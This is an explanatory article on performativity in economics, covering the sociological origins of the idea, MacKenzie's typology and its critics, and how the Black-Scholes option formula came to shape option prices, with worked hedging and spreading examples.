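# Performativity: how models change the systems they describe, from option pricing to AI scaling laws and benchmarks

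## What it means for a model to be performative

A model is performative when people's use of it changes what it describes. The standard example is the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 for the price of an option, a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price on or before a set date. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), which builds on work with Yuval Millo, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that the formula at first matched market prices only roughly, and that traders in Chicago then used it in ways that helped pull prices towards it. The match broke down after the stock market crash of October 1987 and had not returned when MacKenzie wrote.

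If he is right, the formula closely fit prices in the late 1970s partly because people were using it. That is a problem because people usually judge a model by how well it fits the data. A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, but option traders had the formula available while they were setting the prices that economists later used to test it.

### Where the idea came from

The philosopher J. L. Austin coined the word "performative", later applied to markets, for utterances that do something instead of reporting something. Someone who says "I apologize" makes an apology by saying it. Naming a ship and offering a bet work in the same way. These utterances succeed only under certain conditions, which philosophers call felicity conditions. *Do Economists Make Markets?* (MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu, 2007) points out that a sneer ruins an apology, and that a medieval king could make a man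 an outlaw by declaring him one only while enough people accepted the king's right to do so. Financial markets are full of performative utterances. On an exchange that treats spoken agreements as binding, for example, a trader who answers an offer with "done" has made a deal.

The idea of a belief that makes itself true comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, whose son, the economist Robert C. Merton, derived the option formula by a second route. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the elder Merton told a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and within two days it is insolvent. Merton thought this could happen only in human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. In his definition, the prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation"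 and leads people to behave in a way that makes it come true. He warned of a "reign of error", because the prophet can then cite events as proof of having been right from the start. In a footnote, he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the prediction fails.

Merton's real subject was race. In his main example, white trade unionists kept black workers out of their unions because, they said, black workers broke strikes. Shut out of union jobs, many black workers had little choice but to take work from employers whose own staff were on strike. Merton could tell that the exclusion led to the strikebreaking because it had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit black workers. Arguments about financial models mostly lack this kind of comparison between places where people acted on a belief and places where they had stopped.

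Merton required the belief to be false at the outset, but this requirement is hard to defend. Healy, a sociologist who wrote a long commentary on MacKenzie's book in 2006, credits Daya Krishna with pointing out that a bank also stays open because its depositors believe in it, so the healthy bank is as much a self-fulfilling prophecy as the failed one. Barry Barnes, a sociologist of science, developed the point in a 1983 article and a 1988 book. Metal disks are money because people collectively treat them as money, and someone is a leader if followers regard that person as one. Neither belief is mistaken. Barnes ended up describing society as a whole as a huge self-fulfilling prophecy, a distribution of knowledge that refers to itself and that people confirm by acting on it.

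Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, thinks Barnes's definition is far too broad. He would reserve Merton's term for cases where a belief leads to behaviour that makes the belief true, and where at least some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief merely reflected the facts. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left. British drivers keep left because other British drivers do, but they all know this, and they switch sides when they drive in France. Biggs's narrower definition is easier to test. Barnes's is also less informative, because finding an example is no discovery if all of social life qualifies.

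Michel Callon, a French sociologist of science, applied the idea to economics. In the introduction to *The Laws of the Markets*, Callon (1998) argued that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". He used the term broadly; his later definition covers any activity, academic or otherwise, aimed at understanding, analysing or equipping markets. His argument starts from calculation. Buyers and sellers have to list what they could do, work out the consequences and rank them. Callon argued that they need equipment for this, such as figures and written records, because they cannot do it in their heads and their culture does not do it for them. Economics provides some of that equipment, and to that extent it is part of how a market works, as scales and grain elevators are in a grain market.

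### Friedman's engine and MacKenzie's

MacKenzie's title comes from a metaphor in Milton Friedman's 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics", which gave economists their standard reply to the complaint that their models rest on absurd assumptions. Finance models are open to this complaint because they typically assume that investors can trade without moving the price or paying commission, that they can freely sell shares they have borrowed, and that everyone can borrow and lend at one riskless interest rate. Friedman argued that a theory's assumptions are never realistic and that the only test is whether its predictions are accurate enough. He called theory an "engine" for analysing the world and contrasted it with a photograph. Paul Samuelson objected that factual inaccuracy is always a fault in a theory, even if some inaccuracies are worse than others. Friedman's view still prevailed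 in finance. Merton Miller, a leading finance theorist at Chicago, told MacKenzie that people there took it for granted and did not worry about assumptions.

Friedman's engine is a tool for studying the world without changing it. MacKenzie argued that financial economics was an engine in a different sense, a force that transforms its surroundings. This is a problem for Friedman's test, though MacKenzie does not press the point. Accurate predictions are good evidence for a theory only if people's use of the theory did not help bring about what it predicted. Some of finance theory's assumptions were plainly false in the early 1970s but became less false over the following years. The theory itself may have contributed to this, for instance by making options trading respectable.

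### Four terms, one inside another

MacKenzie sorted the possibilities into four, which he applied to any "aspect of economics", whether a theory, a procedure or a data set. Stated for models, they are:

- Generic performativity: participants in a process use a model of that process.
- Effective performativity: their use of the model makes a difference to the process.
- Barnesian performativity: their use makes the process more like the model's description of it.
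- Counterperformativity: their use makes the process less like the model's description of it.

Every effective case is also a generic case, and the effective cases include the Barnesian and counterperformative ones, which do not overlap. MacKenzie drew this as a diagram and warned that the sizes of the regions meant nothing, since he had not tried to estimate how common each form is.

The efficient-market hypothesis provides examples of several of these. The hypothesis, which Eugene Fama put into definitive form, holds that prices in financial markets fully reflect the available information. If so, trying to beat the market is mostly a waste of fees. This idea helped inspire index funds, which buy a broad basket of shares and aim only to match the average. A fund manager who reasons this way is using the hypothesis, which is enough for generic performativity. The case is also one of effective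 performativity, because index funds have grown so large that their trades affect the price of a share when it joins or leaves an index.

The efficient-market hypothesis provides an example of Barnesian performativity. Economists testing it have quite often found anomalies, trading rules that seem to earn more than the hypothesis allows. According to MacKenzie and colleagues, the researchers, or traders close to them, then tend to start using the rule to make money, and once enough people do this the anomaly shrinks or disappears. The failed test has led people to make the hypothesis more accurate. MacKenzie's candidate for counterperformativity is portfolio insurance, a use of option theory that may have worsened the 1987 crash and so helped to end the theory's fit to prices, although he concluded that nobody can tell how much it contributed.

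Much of what economists do affects the world without being either Barnesian or counterperformative. In January 1986 the Harvard economist Jeffrey Sachs advised the Bolivian government to end its hyperinflation by buying up surplus pesos, even if that used up scarce foreign reserves. Hyperinflation did end. If the advice was responsible, then using monetary theory made an enormous difference, but nothing in the story suggests that Bolivia's economy came to obey the theory more closely than before. Sachs said the theory "still worked at thirteen thousand feet", as one would say of a theory that had been right all along.

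### When use may change nothing

A model that people use conspicuously but to no effect is at the weak end of the scale. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions the right to transmit on particular radio frequencies, and economists have long presented these auctions as a triumph for game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. When Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson won the Nobel prize in economics in 2020, the committee's press release featured the auctions as the practical application of their work. An article in the New Statesman (2020) describes this account and disputes it.

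Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah had attacked that story years before. In MacKenzie's summary, their account in effect makes game theory "an empty gloss" on a process that would have come out much the same without it. Nik-Khah (2005), in *Designs on the Mechanism*, found no agreement in the existing accounts on what game theory had contributed or how well the auctions had worked. Nik-Khah (2006), in *What the FCC auctions can tell us about the performativity thesis*, argued against Callon's followers that the evidence did not show game theorists dictating the format and thereby making their theories true. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, replied in *Getting the FCC auctions straight* that theory and laboratory experiments did help to decide between two designs. One sold many licences at once over repeated rounds, with separate bids for each, and the other let bidders bid on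 packages. But he also granted that his account and Nik-Khah's were largely complementary.

Both sides accept that economists took part, but they disagree about how the auctions would have looked without them, which historical records can't show. The New Statesman article suggests an alternative explanation, that market designers worked mostly on projects to privatise public assets and the resulting markets served whoever was paying. If the clients' interests would have produced the same format anyway, the game theory made no difference to it.

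### Why not just say "self-fulfilling prophecy"?

MacKenzie knew that "Barnesian performativity" looked like a new name for Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, and he gave three reasons for using it. One is that he wanted a term that presents the strong cases as part of a wider process, in which economics is built into the way markets operate.

A model can affect people who doubt it, do not understand it or have never heard of it, because it can be built into an algorithm, a routine or a device. The word "prophecy" misses this because it suggests that the effect depends on belief, as it did in Merton's example of a bank run, where the depositors could have saved their bank by changing their minds. A clerk who follows a procedure designed around a pricing model applies the model whatever the clerk believes.

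MacKenzie's remaining reason is that Merton's prophecies start out false or at least arbitrary, and he did not want to suggest that the option formula was like that, or that any formula would have become true if important enough people had endorsed it. He argues that if Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula giving half or double the correct value, and everyone had adopted it without noticing, the formula would not have lasted.

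The formula comes from a model in which a trader can hold a mixture of shares and cash, adjust it continuously, and end up with exactly the same payoffs as an option. The option should therefore cost the same as this "replicating portfolio". If it doesn't, traders can profit from the difference at little or no risk, which is called arbitrage. Suppose the portfolio costs $10 and the botched formula prices the option at $5. A trader can buy the option for $5, sell the portfolio short for $10, and keep the $5 difference, because the option's payoff will cover whatever the trader owes on the portfolio. People who sold options at the formula's price would steadily lose money. If the formula gave a price of $20, the same trade would work in reverse and the buyers would lose. Either way, the losers would stop using the formula or the arbitrageurs would force prices away from it.

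The argument does limit how much effect using a model can have, but it does not show that only one formula could have held. Trading costs money and carries risk, so arbitrage closes wide gaps much more reliably than narrow ones. US option markets have also sustained two different patterns of prices, one before the 1987 crash and another after it. Using the formula could therefore have had some effect on where prices settled, though nothing close to a factor of two.

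"Barnesian performativity" overlaps a great deal with Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, but the two are not the same, although Biggs considers the former just one more relabelling of the latter. Biggs's own test is whether reality would have changed to match if the people involved had believed something different. A teacher's high opinion of a pupil passes the test if the same teacher, believing the pupil mediocre, would have taught in a way that produced mediocre results. The option formula passes only in part, because a belief in the halved formula would not have produced a stable market at half the price. Biggs's definition also requires someone to be confused about what is going on, and MacKenzie's does not.

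### How to tell whether it happened

MacKenzie proposes testing for Barnesian performativity by comparing prices and market conditions, such as the cost of trading, before and after a model came into wide use. If they moved towards the model, that is consistent with Barnesian performativity but, as he acknowledges, does not prove it, because the change could have had other causes.

Even establishing the movement is difficult. The option formula requires the share's volatility, meaning how much its price fluctuates. Nobody can observe that directly, so there is no single theoretical price to compare with the market price. Market prices can also be hard to establish. Koray Caliskan, who studied cotton trading, found that the "world price" of cotton is constructed through an elaborate process of averaging and subjective adjustment. Theory can even affect how typing errors in the data are corrected.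 The researchers who compiled the main American database of share prices assumed that one month's price change is nearly independent of the next month's. So when a price jumped by more than about 10 per cent and then jumped back by a similar amount, their program flagged the middle figure as a probable mistake. The rule was sensible, but it assumed a feature of the market that finance theorists also wanted to test.

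It helps to split the claim into four questions, which apply to any model and not only to the ones used in finance:

1. Do participants use the model?
2. Does their use matter?
3. Does the system move towards the model's description?
4. Would it have done so anyway?

A model is generically performative if people use it within the system it describes, and effectively performative if that use also changes the system. The performativity is Barnesian if the use makes the system more like the model, and it is called counterperformativity if the use makes the system less like the model.

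These questions call for different kinds of evidence. A researcher can often find out whether people use a model by interviewing them and examining their tools, since some users will be running a model they could not name. Finding out whether the use matters requires a comparison with and without it. The direction of movement has to be measured, with the difficulties just described. The last question is the hardest, and a before-and-after comparison alone cannot answer it. In MacKenzie's own case, as he acknowledges, the formula may simply have been the right way to price options, and traders may have taken a few years to learn it. Prices would then have moved towards the formula as he describes, but what he calls "Barnesian performativity" would just be a market becoming efficient.

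In some fields, researchers can test for performativity by experiment. Biggs describes the classic design, in which researchers tell teachers that certain pupils, in fact picked at random, have unusual potential, then compare those pupils with the rest at the end of the year. Because the pupils were picked at random, any difference must come from the teachers' expectations. Researchers can't randomly assign a pricing formula to half of the world's options exchanges. MacKenzie accepts that certainty is out of reach here and treats the matter as an ordinary question of historical causation, which evidence can inform but not settle. That seems the right approach, provided that evidence consistent with performativity is not later treated as proof of it.

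### Mäki: the wrong word

The philosopher Uskali Mäki (2013), in *Performativity: Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, objects to applying the vocabulary of performativity to economics. Saying "I promise" constitutes the promise rather than causing it. Writing down an economic model does not change a market in this way. The model affects a market only if people learn it, calculate with it, persuade colleagues of it and trade on it, and each of those steps is a further action with its own causes and effects.

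Austin distinguished what a speaker does in saying something from what the speaker causes by saying it. Someone who says "I'll shoot you" has made a threat as soon as the words are out. The words may also alarm the listener, but the alarm is an effect and may not follow. The influence of economics on markets resembles the alarm. Mäki adds that performing an act means carrying it out completely, as someone who promises 100 euros has promised all 100. Making a market somewhat more like a model therefore does not count as performing the model.

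Mäki does find real performatives in markets, in the contracts, bids and promises that traders make. These are constitutive links in a long causal chain, and he complains that applying the same word to the whole chain makes them hard to pick out. He also notes that engineers use physics to build bridges and that this use makes a difference, so on MacKenzie's definitions physics seems to "perform" bridges. Nobody uses the word that way, and he sees no reason to adopt the usage.

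This is quite a serious problem for the word "performative". MacKenzie had already half conceded the point when he changed his name for the strong form from "Austinian" to "Barnesian", because readers took him to be doing linguistic philosophy. The new name has a bit of the same problem, since the link really is constitutive in Barnes's favourite examples. A disk is money because people treat it as money, but thinking a formula correct does not make option prices agree with it unless somebody trades.

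Mäki explicitly leaves aside whether the evidence supports the thesis itself. MacKenzie (2006), in *Is Economics Performative?*, had stated the general claim that economics "does things" instead of only describing a reality it does not affect, and this claim is coherent when read causally. If anything, the objection improves the thesis by clarifying what kind of evidence it needs. Supporting a causal claim requires evidence about what would have happened otherwise, whereas a constitutive claim needs only the right words in the right circumstances.

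The bridge comparison works against the generic and effective senses of performativity, which do cover physics and bridges, but not against the Barnesian sense, because building a bridge leaves the laws of mechanics exactly as accurate as they were. The objection counts most against Callon's slogan, which suggests that economics shapes the economy *rather than* observing it. As Mäki notices, a process can become more like a model's description only if the model does describe it, more or less truly. The Barnesian definition therefore assumes that economic models describe the economy, which the slogan seems to deny.

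### Healy: too easy at one end

Economies consist of what people do, so in a loose sense people "perform" every market by taking part in it. Healy thinks a performativity thesis that is true only for that reason is not worth having. Everyone agrees that the opposite extreme, the claim that authority can make any formula true, is false. Healy asks whether there is anything interesting between the two that sociologists did not already understand.

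Healy suspects that the weak senses of performativity describe nothing new. Much of MacKenzie's history concerns exchange officials and economists who lobbied regulators, recruited members and made derivatives respectable. Sociologists have studied such activities for decades as institution-building and political legitimation. Healy also notices that MacKenzie hardly uses the terms "generic" and "effective" after his opening chapter, which suggests that MacKenzie did not find them very useful either.

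Generic performativity, as MacKenzie defines it, is not trivially true. Many economic models are never used outside academic journals, so whether a given one has been is an empirical question. But the standard is low, and meeting it shows very little. Reports that practitioners use a model are best treated as a reason to ask whether the use matters, not as findings about performativity in themselves. Healy makes a related point about Barnesian performativity, which is logically the strongest kind but not necessarily the most common or the most consequential. Even in options, it may have been one of several causes of the market's success.

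He does think the option formula is a real case of performativity, because traders were hunting for the same price discrepancies that economists used to test the model. But he thinks MacKenzie underplays the reason it worked. An erroneous formula could have gone through the same loop of use and testing, but its users would have lost money. So the formula must have captured something about how options can be priced under the rules and institutions of that market. MacKenzie's own argument about the halved formula implies this, yet in explaining the formula's popularity he emphasizes its public availability and the intuitive appeal of its main ingredient.

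Healy reconciles the two sides with an example from Wittgenstein, who imagined a game in which whoever starts can always win by a simple trick that no player has noticed. The rules had always allowed the trick, so the person who points it out has discovered something, but after that nobody can go on playing as before. On this view, the option formula can be both a discovery about the market and a cause of what the market became.

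## How the Black-Scholes formula came to act on option prices

An option to buy an asset is a "call", an option to sell one is a "put", and the price written into the contract is the strike price. Suppose a share trades at $100, and a call with a strike price of $100 lets its holder buy the share in three months. If the share is then at $112, the holder can buy it for $100 and sell it for $112, so the call is worth $12. If the share is below $100, the call is worth nothing, and the holder loses only what they paid for it. The seller wants payment for taking the other side of this contract, and Black and Scholes set out to calculate how much that payment should be.

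A call option's value depends heavily on the share's volatility, which finance theorists measure as the standard deviation of the share's annual return. If a share has a volatility of 20%, its return falls within 20 percentage points of its average in roughly two years out of three. Calls on more volatile shares are worth more because the holder gains more from a large rise than from a small one, but loses no more from a large fall.

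People have traded options since at least the seventeenth century and priced them by rules of thumb. By the 1960s several American researchers had derived formulas by treating share prices as random. But, as MacKenzie explains in *Is Economics Performative?*, these formulas required numbers that were extremely hard to measure, such as the return investors expected from the share and the extra return they demanded for bearing risk. Black and Scholes, with help from Robert C. Merton, found that they could price an option without either number.

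### Building an option out of shares and cash

If a share rises by $1, a call on it gains less than $1, because the share may still finish below the strike price. If the call gains 57 cents, a seller of the call who also owns 0.57 of a share loses 57 cents on the call and makes 57 cents on the shares. The 0.57 is the option's delta, so traders call this delta hedging. Delta changes as the share price moves and time passes, so the seller has to keep buying and selling shares to maintain the hedge.

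The mathematics follows from this hedge. Write V for the option's value, S for the share price, t for time, σ for volatility and r for the riskless interest rate. Delta is then ∂V/∂S, the rate at which V changes with S. Over a very short interval dt, the option's value changes by

(∂V/∂t) dt + (∂V/∂S) dS + ½ (∂²V/∂S²) (dS)²

Under the model's assumptions, (dS)² equals σ²S² dt, which is not random. The only random part is the middle term, and an investor who owns the option and has sold delta shares short cancels it out. The investor's position is now riskless, so it must earn the riskless rate on the money tied up in it, which is V − S ∂V/∂S. Any other return would create an opportunity for arbitrage. Setting the two sides equal gives the Black-Scholes equation:

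∂V/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²V/∂S² + rS ∂V/∂S − rV = 0

The share's expected return does not appear, because it affected the option only through dS. Two people who disagree about whether the share will rise or fall should therefore agree on the price of the call if they agree on the share's volatility.

For a call, the solution is the Black-Scholes formula:

C = S N(d₁) − K e^(−rT) N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

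d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

The symbols are:

- C: the price of the call
- S: the current share price
- K: the strike price
- T: the time until the option expires, in years
- r: the riskless interest rate per year, compounded continuously
- σ: the share's volatility per year
- N(x): the probability that a standard normal variable, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is below x
- ln and e: the natural logarithm and its base, about 2.718

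In the call from the start of this section, S and K are both $100 and T is a quarter of a year. If the interest rate is 5% and volatility is 20%, then d₁ is 0.175 and d₂ is 0.075, and a table of the normal distribution gives N(d₁) = 0.56946 and N(d₂) = 0.52989. The first half of the formula comes to $56.946 and the second half to $52.331, so the call is worth the difference, about $4.61.

The two halves also give the holdings that copy the option. N(d₁) is delta, so a trader who wants to copy the call buys 0.57 of a share for about $57, borrows about $52 of the cost, and pays the $4.61 himself or herself. If the share then rises to $101, delta rises to about 0.61, and the trader borrows more to buy another 0.04 of a share.

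Edward Thorp, a mathematician who traded options, had already been hedging them with shares in the same proportions as Black and Scholes. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, explains that Thorp did not go on to make their argument because it assumed that a properly hedged position could earn only the riskless rate, and he and his collaborator Sheen Kassouf were regularly earning far more. Trading like his could nevertheless help to make that assumption true.

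The model's main assumptions were:

- The share pays no dividends, and the holder can use the option only on its expiry date.
- The logarithm of the share price follows a random walk with normally distributed steps and constant volatility.
- Investors can trade, borrow and sell short without the usual costs and limits, as in other finance models. They can also trade at any moment and buy shares entirely with borrowed money.

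MacKenzie calls the assumptions about market conditions in the last item "wildly unrealistic" for 1973. Commissions were high, American rules stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit, and short sellers usually earned little or no interest on the cash from their sales.

### Running the formula backwards

Every input to the formula except volatility is easy to look up. The relevant volatility is how much the share price will move before the option expires, so past prices are only a guide. Traders can enter an estimate of volatility into the formula to get an option price. They can also start with the option's market price and find the volatility that would produce it, which is called the implied volatility.

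Suppose that the call worth $4.61 at 20% volatility is selling for 35% more, or about $6.23. The formula gives a price below $6.23 at 25% volatility and above it at 30%. Narrowing the range gives an implied volatility of about 28%. This could mean either that the call is overpriced or that other traders expect the share to be more volatile than the person using the formula does.

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern organised options exchange, opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein, who worked for the securities firm Donaldson, Lufkin and Jenrette, had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices. According to his account in MacKenzie, calls were selling for perhaps 30 to 40% more than the model's values when the exchange opened, and he phoned Scholes in a panic to say, "Your model is a joke." Scholes asked for the prices, conferred with Merton and reported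 that the model was right. Gladstein then asked his firm for more money to trade with.

If enough people traded on that belief, they could push prices towards the formula whether or not the original prices had been wrong. The formula could also come to fit the market if the market changed in ways that made the model's assumptions more accurate. MacKenzie and Millo, in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), attribute the formula's success to both processes.

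### Getting the exchange approved

Before 1973, Americans traded options in a small, improvised market in New York. Options had a poor reputation because many people regarded them as bets on share prices. Britain banned them in 1734 and again in 1834, though traders widely ignored the bans, and Illinois outlawed them in 1874. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, was also suspicious of options, because Congress had created it in 1934 after a crash that many people blamed on speculation in shares and options.

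The Chicago Board of Trade, an exchange best known for grain futures, needed the SEC's permission to set up an options exchange. Reports by economists helped to make options look respectable. *Constructing a market, performing theory* argues that economics was crucial to creating derivatives exchanges because it helped to restore the legitimacy that derivatives had lost.

The SEC had other reasons to change its mind. Millo (2004), in *Creation of a Market Network*, traces them to a huge study of the securities markets that SEC staff and outside experts carried out in the early 1960s. The study gave the agency a reputation for expertise and the confidence to challenge the New York Stock Exchange. Over the following years, in Millo's account, the SEC came to see the options proposal as a useful regulatory asset rather than a threat to its goals. Economists' arguments were one influence among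 several, and it is hard to say whether the SEC would have refused without them.

The formula also shouldn't be credited with what economists in general did, because the exchange opened before the issue of the *Journal of Political Economy* that carried Black and Scholes's main paper had appeared. The formula may have helped to keep options respectable afterwards. Burton Rissman, a former lawyer for the exchange, told MacKenzie in a 1999 interview that it made the gambling issue "fall away", because officials came to see options trading as efficient pricing and hedging. He added that this was his own judgement. His testimony about the mood of the time is informed, but it comes from one person on the exchange's side.

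### Making the assumptions less false

Buying and selling shares became cheaper soon after the options exchange opened. The New York Stock Exchange required its members to charge fixed minimum commissions until 1 May 1975. A hedger who adjusts a position repeatedly pays a commission each time, so lower commissions brought the market closer to the model's assumption that trading costs nothing. The formula did not cause this change. Millo describes a long campaign against the fixed rates by the SEC, which thought them unfair to brokers outside the New York exchange.

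Short selling also became easier. A short seller borrows shares and sells them. In the 1970s, the broker who arranged the loan usually held the cash from the sale and kept all the interest. Americans had distrusted short selling since the 1930s. As it gradually became acceptable again, pension funds began lending out their shares for extra income, and the cost of borrowing shares fell, though less dramatically than commissions. Data feeds also improved, which helped because traders need current share prices to adjust a hedge promptly.

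From 1982, traders could use futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to much the same effect as buying or short-selling a large block of shares. The futures were much cheaper to trade than the shares and tied up very little money. When options on share indices began trading in 1983, the model's assumptions about costs, borrowing and short selling were much closer to the truth for them than they had been for any option ten years earlier. MacKenzie accepts that most of these changes had little directly to do with the model. He gives more weight to new technology, free-market economics and the political climate that helped elect Ronald Reagan in 1980.

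The formula had a much more direct effect on Regulation T, a Federal Reserve rule that limited how much investors could borrow to buy shares. Suppose a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell options, sells one contract of the $4.61 call. A contract usually covers 100 shares, so the sale brings in about $461. The hedge requires 57 shares, which cost about $5,700. The model assumes that the trader can borrow the remaining $5,200 or so, but Regulation T restricted this borrowing.

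The authorities made an exception for these hedges. Market makers could buy the shares entirely with borrowed money, as long as they held close to the number that the model prescribed. MacKenzie calls this "a delightfully direct loop of performativity", because people used the model to make one of its assumptions true. The exception applied only to market makers, and ordinary investors still faced the borrowing limits.

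The formula also assumes that trading is free, and large investment banks later came close to meeting this assumption. A bank that holds thousands of derivatives can use option theory to break them down into their separate risks, many of which cancel out. It then needs to hedge only what is left, which is often small compared with the whole portfolio, so its trading costs per contract are very low. The theory helped lower these costs, but mostly for institutions big enough to hold such portfolios.

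These changes can affect option prices only indirectly, by making it cheaper to trade on the difference between an option's market price and the formula's price. Smaller differences then become worth trading on, but to act on them, people on the trading floor needed the formula's prices in front of them.

### Black's sheets

Calculating a price by hand takes logarithms and a table of the normal distribution, which was impossible to manage amid the shouting and signalling of a trading floor. Programmable calculators went on sale in the mid-1970s, but most traders found them too slow, because a good price could vanish in the few seconds it took to enter the numbers. Black solved this problem with paper sheets of prices worked out by computer. By 1975 he was selling them for all the options on American exchanges. Sheets for 100 stocks, with three volatility estimates per stock, cost $300 a month,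 and those for a single stock with one estimate cost $15.

Black designed his sheets to be read quickly. A trader found the share price down the left-hand side, then the strike price, and read across to the option's value on each of the coming Fridays. Each value had its delta beside it in smaller figures. Black estimated the volatilities himself and adjusted for dividends, which the original model ignored. Traders rolled the sheets into cylinders so that only the rows they needed were showing.

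Some floor traders mocked colleagues who used Black's sheets, and the sheets also had competitors. According to MacKenzie, the 1979 edition of *The Stock Options Manual*, a popular guide by Gary Gastineau, listed fifteen advisory services. Five, including Black's, supplied prices from the Black-Scholes model or a variant of it, and four used statistical studies of past prices. The statistical approach was largely based on Kassouf's model, which had six coefficients to estimate. The Black-Scholes model required an estimate only of volatility, which traders could argue about in ordinary conversation. Black, Scholes and Merton had also published all the details of their model, while others had a financial reason to keep theirs secret. Gastineau had developed a model that he thought was better, but he reserved its results for certain clients and recommended Black's sheets to his readers.

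Some people copied the prices on Black's sheets. When the economist Mark Rubinstein began trading on the Pacific Stock Exchange in San Francisco in April 1976, he compared the market prices on the screen with Black's sheet and found them identical. "I said to myself, 'academics have triumphed'", he told MacKenzie. Such a close match was unusual, but it is the clearest example of the formula setting prices without arbitrage. Traders also used the model to anticipate option prices, according to Brisset's summary of MacKenzie and Millo's argument.

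### Losses, risk managers and cheaper sellers

Heavy losses in April 1978, when share prices jumped, led more traders to use models. Such a jump is dangerous for people who have sold calls. In the worked example, a seller receives $461 for a contract on 100 shares. If the share price suddenly rises from $100 to $110, buying the contract back costs about $1,199, a loss of nearly $740. A seller who had bought the 57 shares indicated by the delta would have made $570 on them and lost only about $170 overall. Experience and caution could have taught traders to hold some shares, but the sheets showed how many to hold.

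Clearing firms, which guaranteed traders' deals, also cared about deltas because they inherited the debts of any trader who went bankrupt. A trader might hold shares and dozens of different options, and the model let the firm add up their deltas to find the trader's total exposure to a given share. If the total was near zero, a small move in the share price would do little harm. This put pressure on traders sceptical of the model to consult it too, although MacKenzie doubts how strictly clearing firms enforced limits on this exposure, since a trader who disliked one firm's controls could move to a more relaxed firm.

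Competition among sellers also affected people who didn't believe in the formula. Anyone who meets the exchange's requirements can create an option by selling it, so the supply isn't fixed. Suppose most sellers are asking $6.23 for the call in the worked example, but a few trust the formula and estimate volatility at 20%. They think the call costs only $4.61 to reproduce, so they can offer it for $5.50 and still expect a profit. The other sellers then have to lower their prices or lose customers. Gastineau complained in 1975 that widespread use of the model could depress and distort option prices in this way.

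Lower prices may have helped the exchange to grow. Earlier booms in options trading had usually died out, arguably because options were so expensive that buyers could seldom profit. The formula and its hedging methods made sellers confident enough to charge less. As trading on the organised exchange increased, trading costs fell, and traders could profit from smaller price discrepancies.

### Spreading

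Hedging every option with shares was still expensive for many traders, because they had to keep adjusting the number of shares they held. They could use the model more cheaply by hedging one option with another on the same share, which they called spreading. Traders were already spreading before Black began his service, and the introduction he sent to subscribers explained how to do it with his sheets.

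Take two three-month calls on the same $100 share, with interest again at 5%. Their market prices imply different volatilities, 18% for one and 24% for the other. A trader has a sheet that assumes 20%:

| | Call A | Call B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strike price | $100 | $105 |
| Market price per share | $4.22 | $3.25 |
| Implied volatility | 18% | 24% |
| Price on the sheet | $4.61 | $2.48 |
| Delta for a 100-share contract | 57 | 38 |

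Call A costs more in dollars, but it is the cheap one in the model's terms. The same share cannot have two different volatilities over the same three months, so on the model's assumptions the two prices are inconsistent. The trader exploits this in three steps:

1. Buy Call A, which is 39 cents below the sheet price, and sell Call B, which is 77 cents above it.
2. Use the deltas to choose the quantities. Since 57 is one and a half times 38, buy two contracts of A for every three of B sold. If the share rises by $1, the A contracts gain 2 × $57 = $114 and the B contracts lose 3 × $38 = $114.
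3. Close both positions once the implied volatilities have moved together. If both options quickly move to the sheet prices while the share stays at $100, the profit is about $309 before trading costs.

The trade helps close the gap. Buying Call A tends to push its price up, which raises its implied volatility above 18%. Selling Call B tends to push its price down, which lowers its implied volatility below 24%. One small trade may have no noticeable effect, but many traders with similar sheets will be buying and selling the same options. They have reason to continue until the gap is too small to cover their costs, which is why the fall in commissions mattered.

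Spreading also works when the volatility estimate is wrong. If the two implied volatilities meet at 18%, the trader makes about $344, and if they meet at 24%, about $236. A trader who expected volatility of 28% would think both calls were too cheap, but would still find Call A the better bargain and could buy it to hedge a sale of Call B. So traders who disagreed about how much the share would move could still trade in the same direction.

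The trade still carries risk. The deltas balance only for small moves in the share price, and this trader has sold three contracts but bought only two. The trader will lose money if the position is left unchanged until expiry and the share finishes above about $116. The gap may also widen before it narrows. These risks and trading costs limit how closely spreading can bring prices into line.

Implied volatility, which can only be calculated with an option pricing model, made it possible to organise this kind of trading on a large scale. The Chicago firm O'Connor and Associates had traders on several exchanges who reported prices to headquarters as implied volatilities. To "buy Arco on a 15" meant to buy an option on the oil company Atlantic Richfield at an implied volatility of 15%. If a colleague in San Francisco could buy an option on another big oil company on a 13, headquarters could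 tell at once that the second option looked cheaper, even though the shares, strikes and dollar prices were all different.

Spreading and competition among sellers should affect option prices differently. When sellers who trust the formula undercut the rest, the general level of option prices falls. Spreading brings the implied volatilities of different options closer together but does little to determine the level they converge on. If every call on a share implied a volatility of 28%, a spreader would have nothing to trade, even if the share's volatility later turned out to be 20%. Spreading should therefore do most to help the formula pass a test of whether options on the same share have the same implied volatility, the test Rubinstein later ran on Chicago prices.

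## Whether option prices came to fit the formula, and why

Option prices can fit the Black-Scholes formula in level, in shape, or in both. They fit in level if the volatility they imply is close to the share's actual volatility. They fit in shape if options on the same share imply the same volatility at every strike price, so that a graph of implied volatility against strike price is flat.

MacKenzie tells the history in three phases. When the Chicago exchange opened in 1973, prices fitted the formula only roughly. The fit improved quickly, was good by 1976, and became even better when options on share indices appeared in the early 1980s. After the crash of October 1987 it got much worse and stayed that way. The relevant studies cover different years, and some measured the level while others measured the shape, which matters a lot for deciding what the formula did.

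### How expensive options were

Gladstein recalled that calls sold for 30 to 40% more than the model's values in 1973, which is evidence of a poor fit. But this is one man's memory, and the size of the gap depends on the volatility estimate used to calculate those values.

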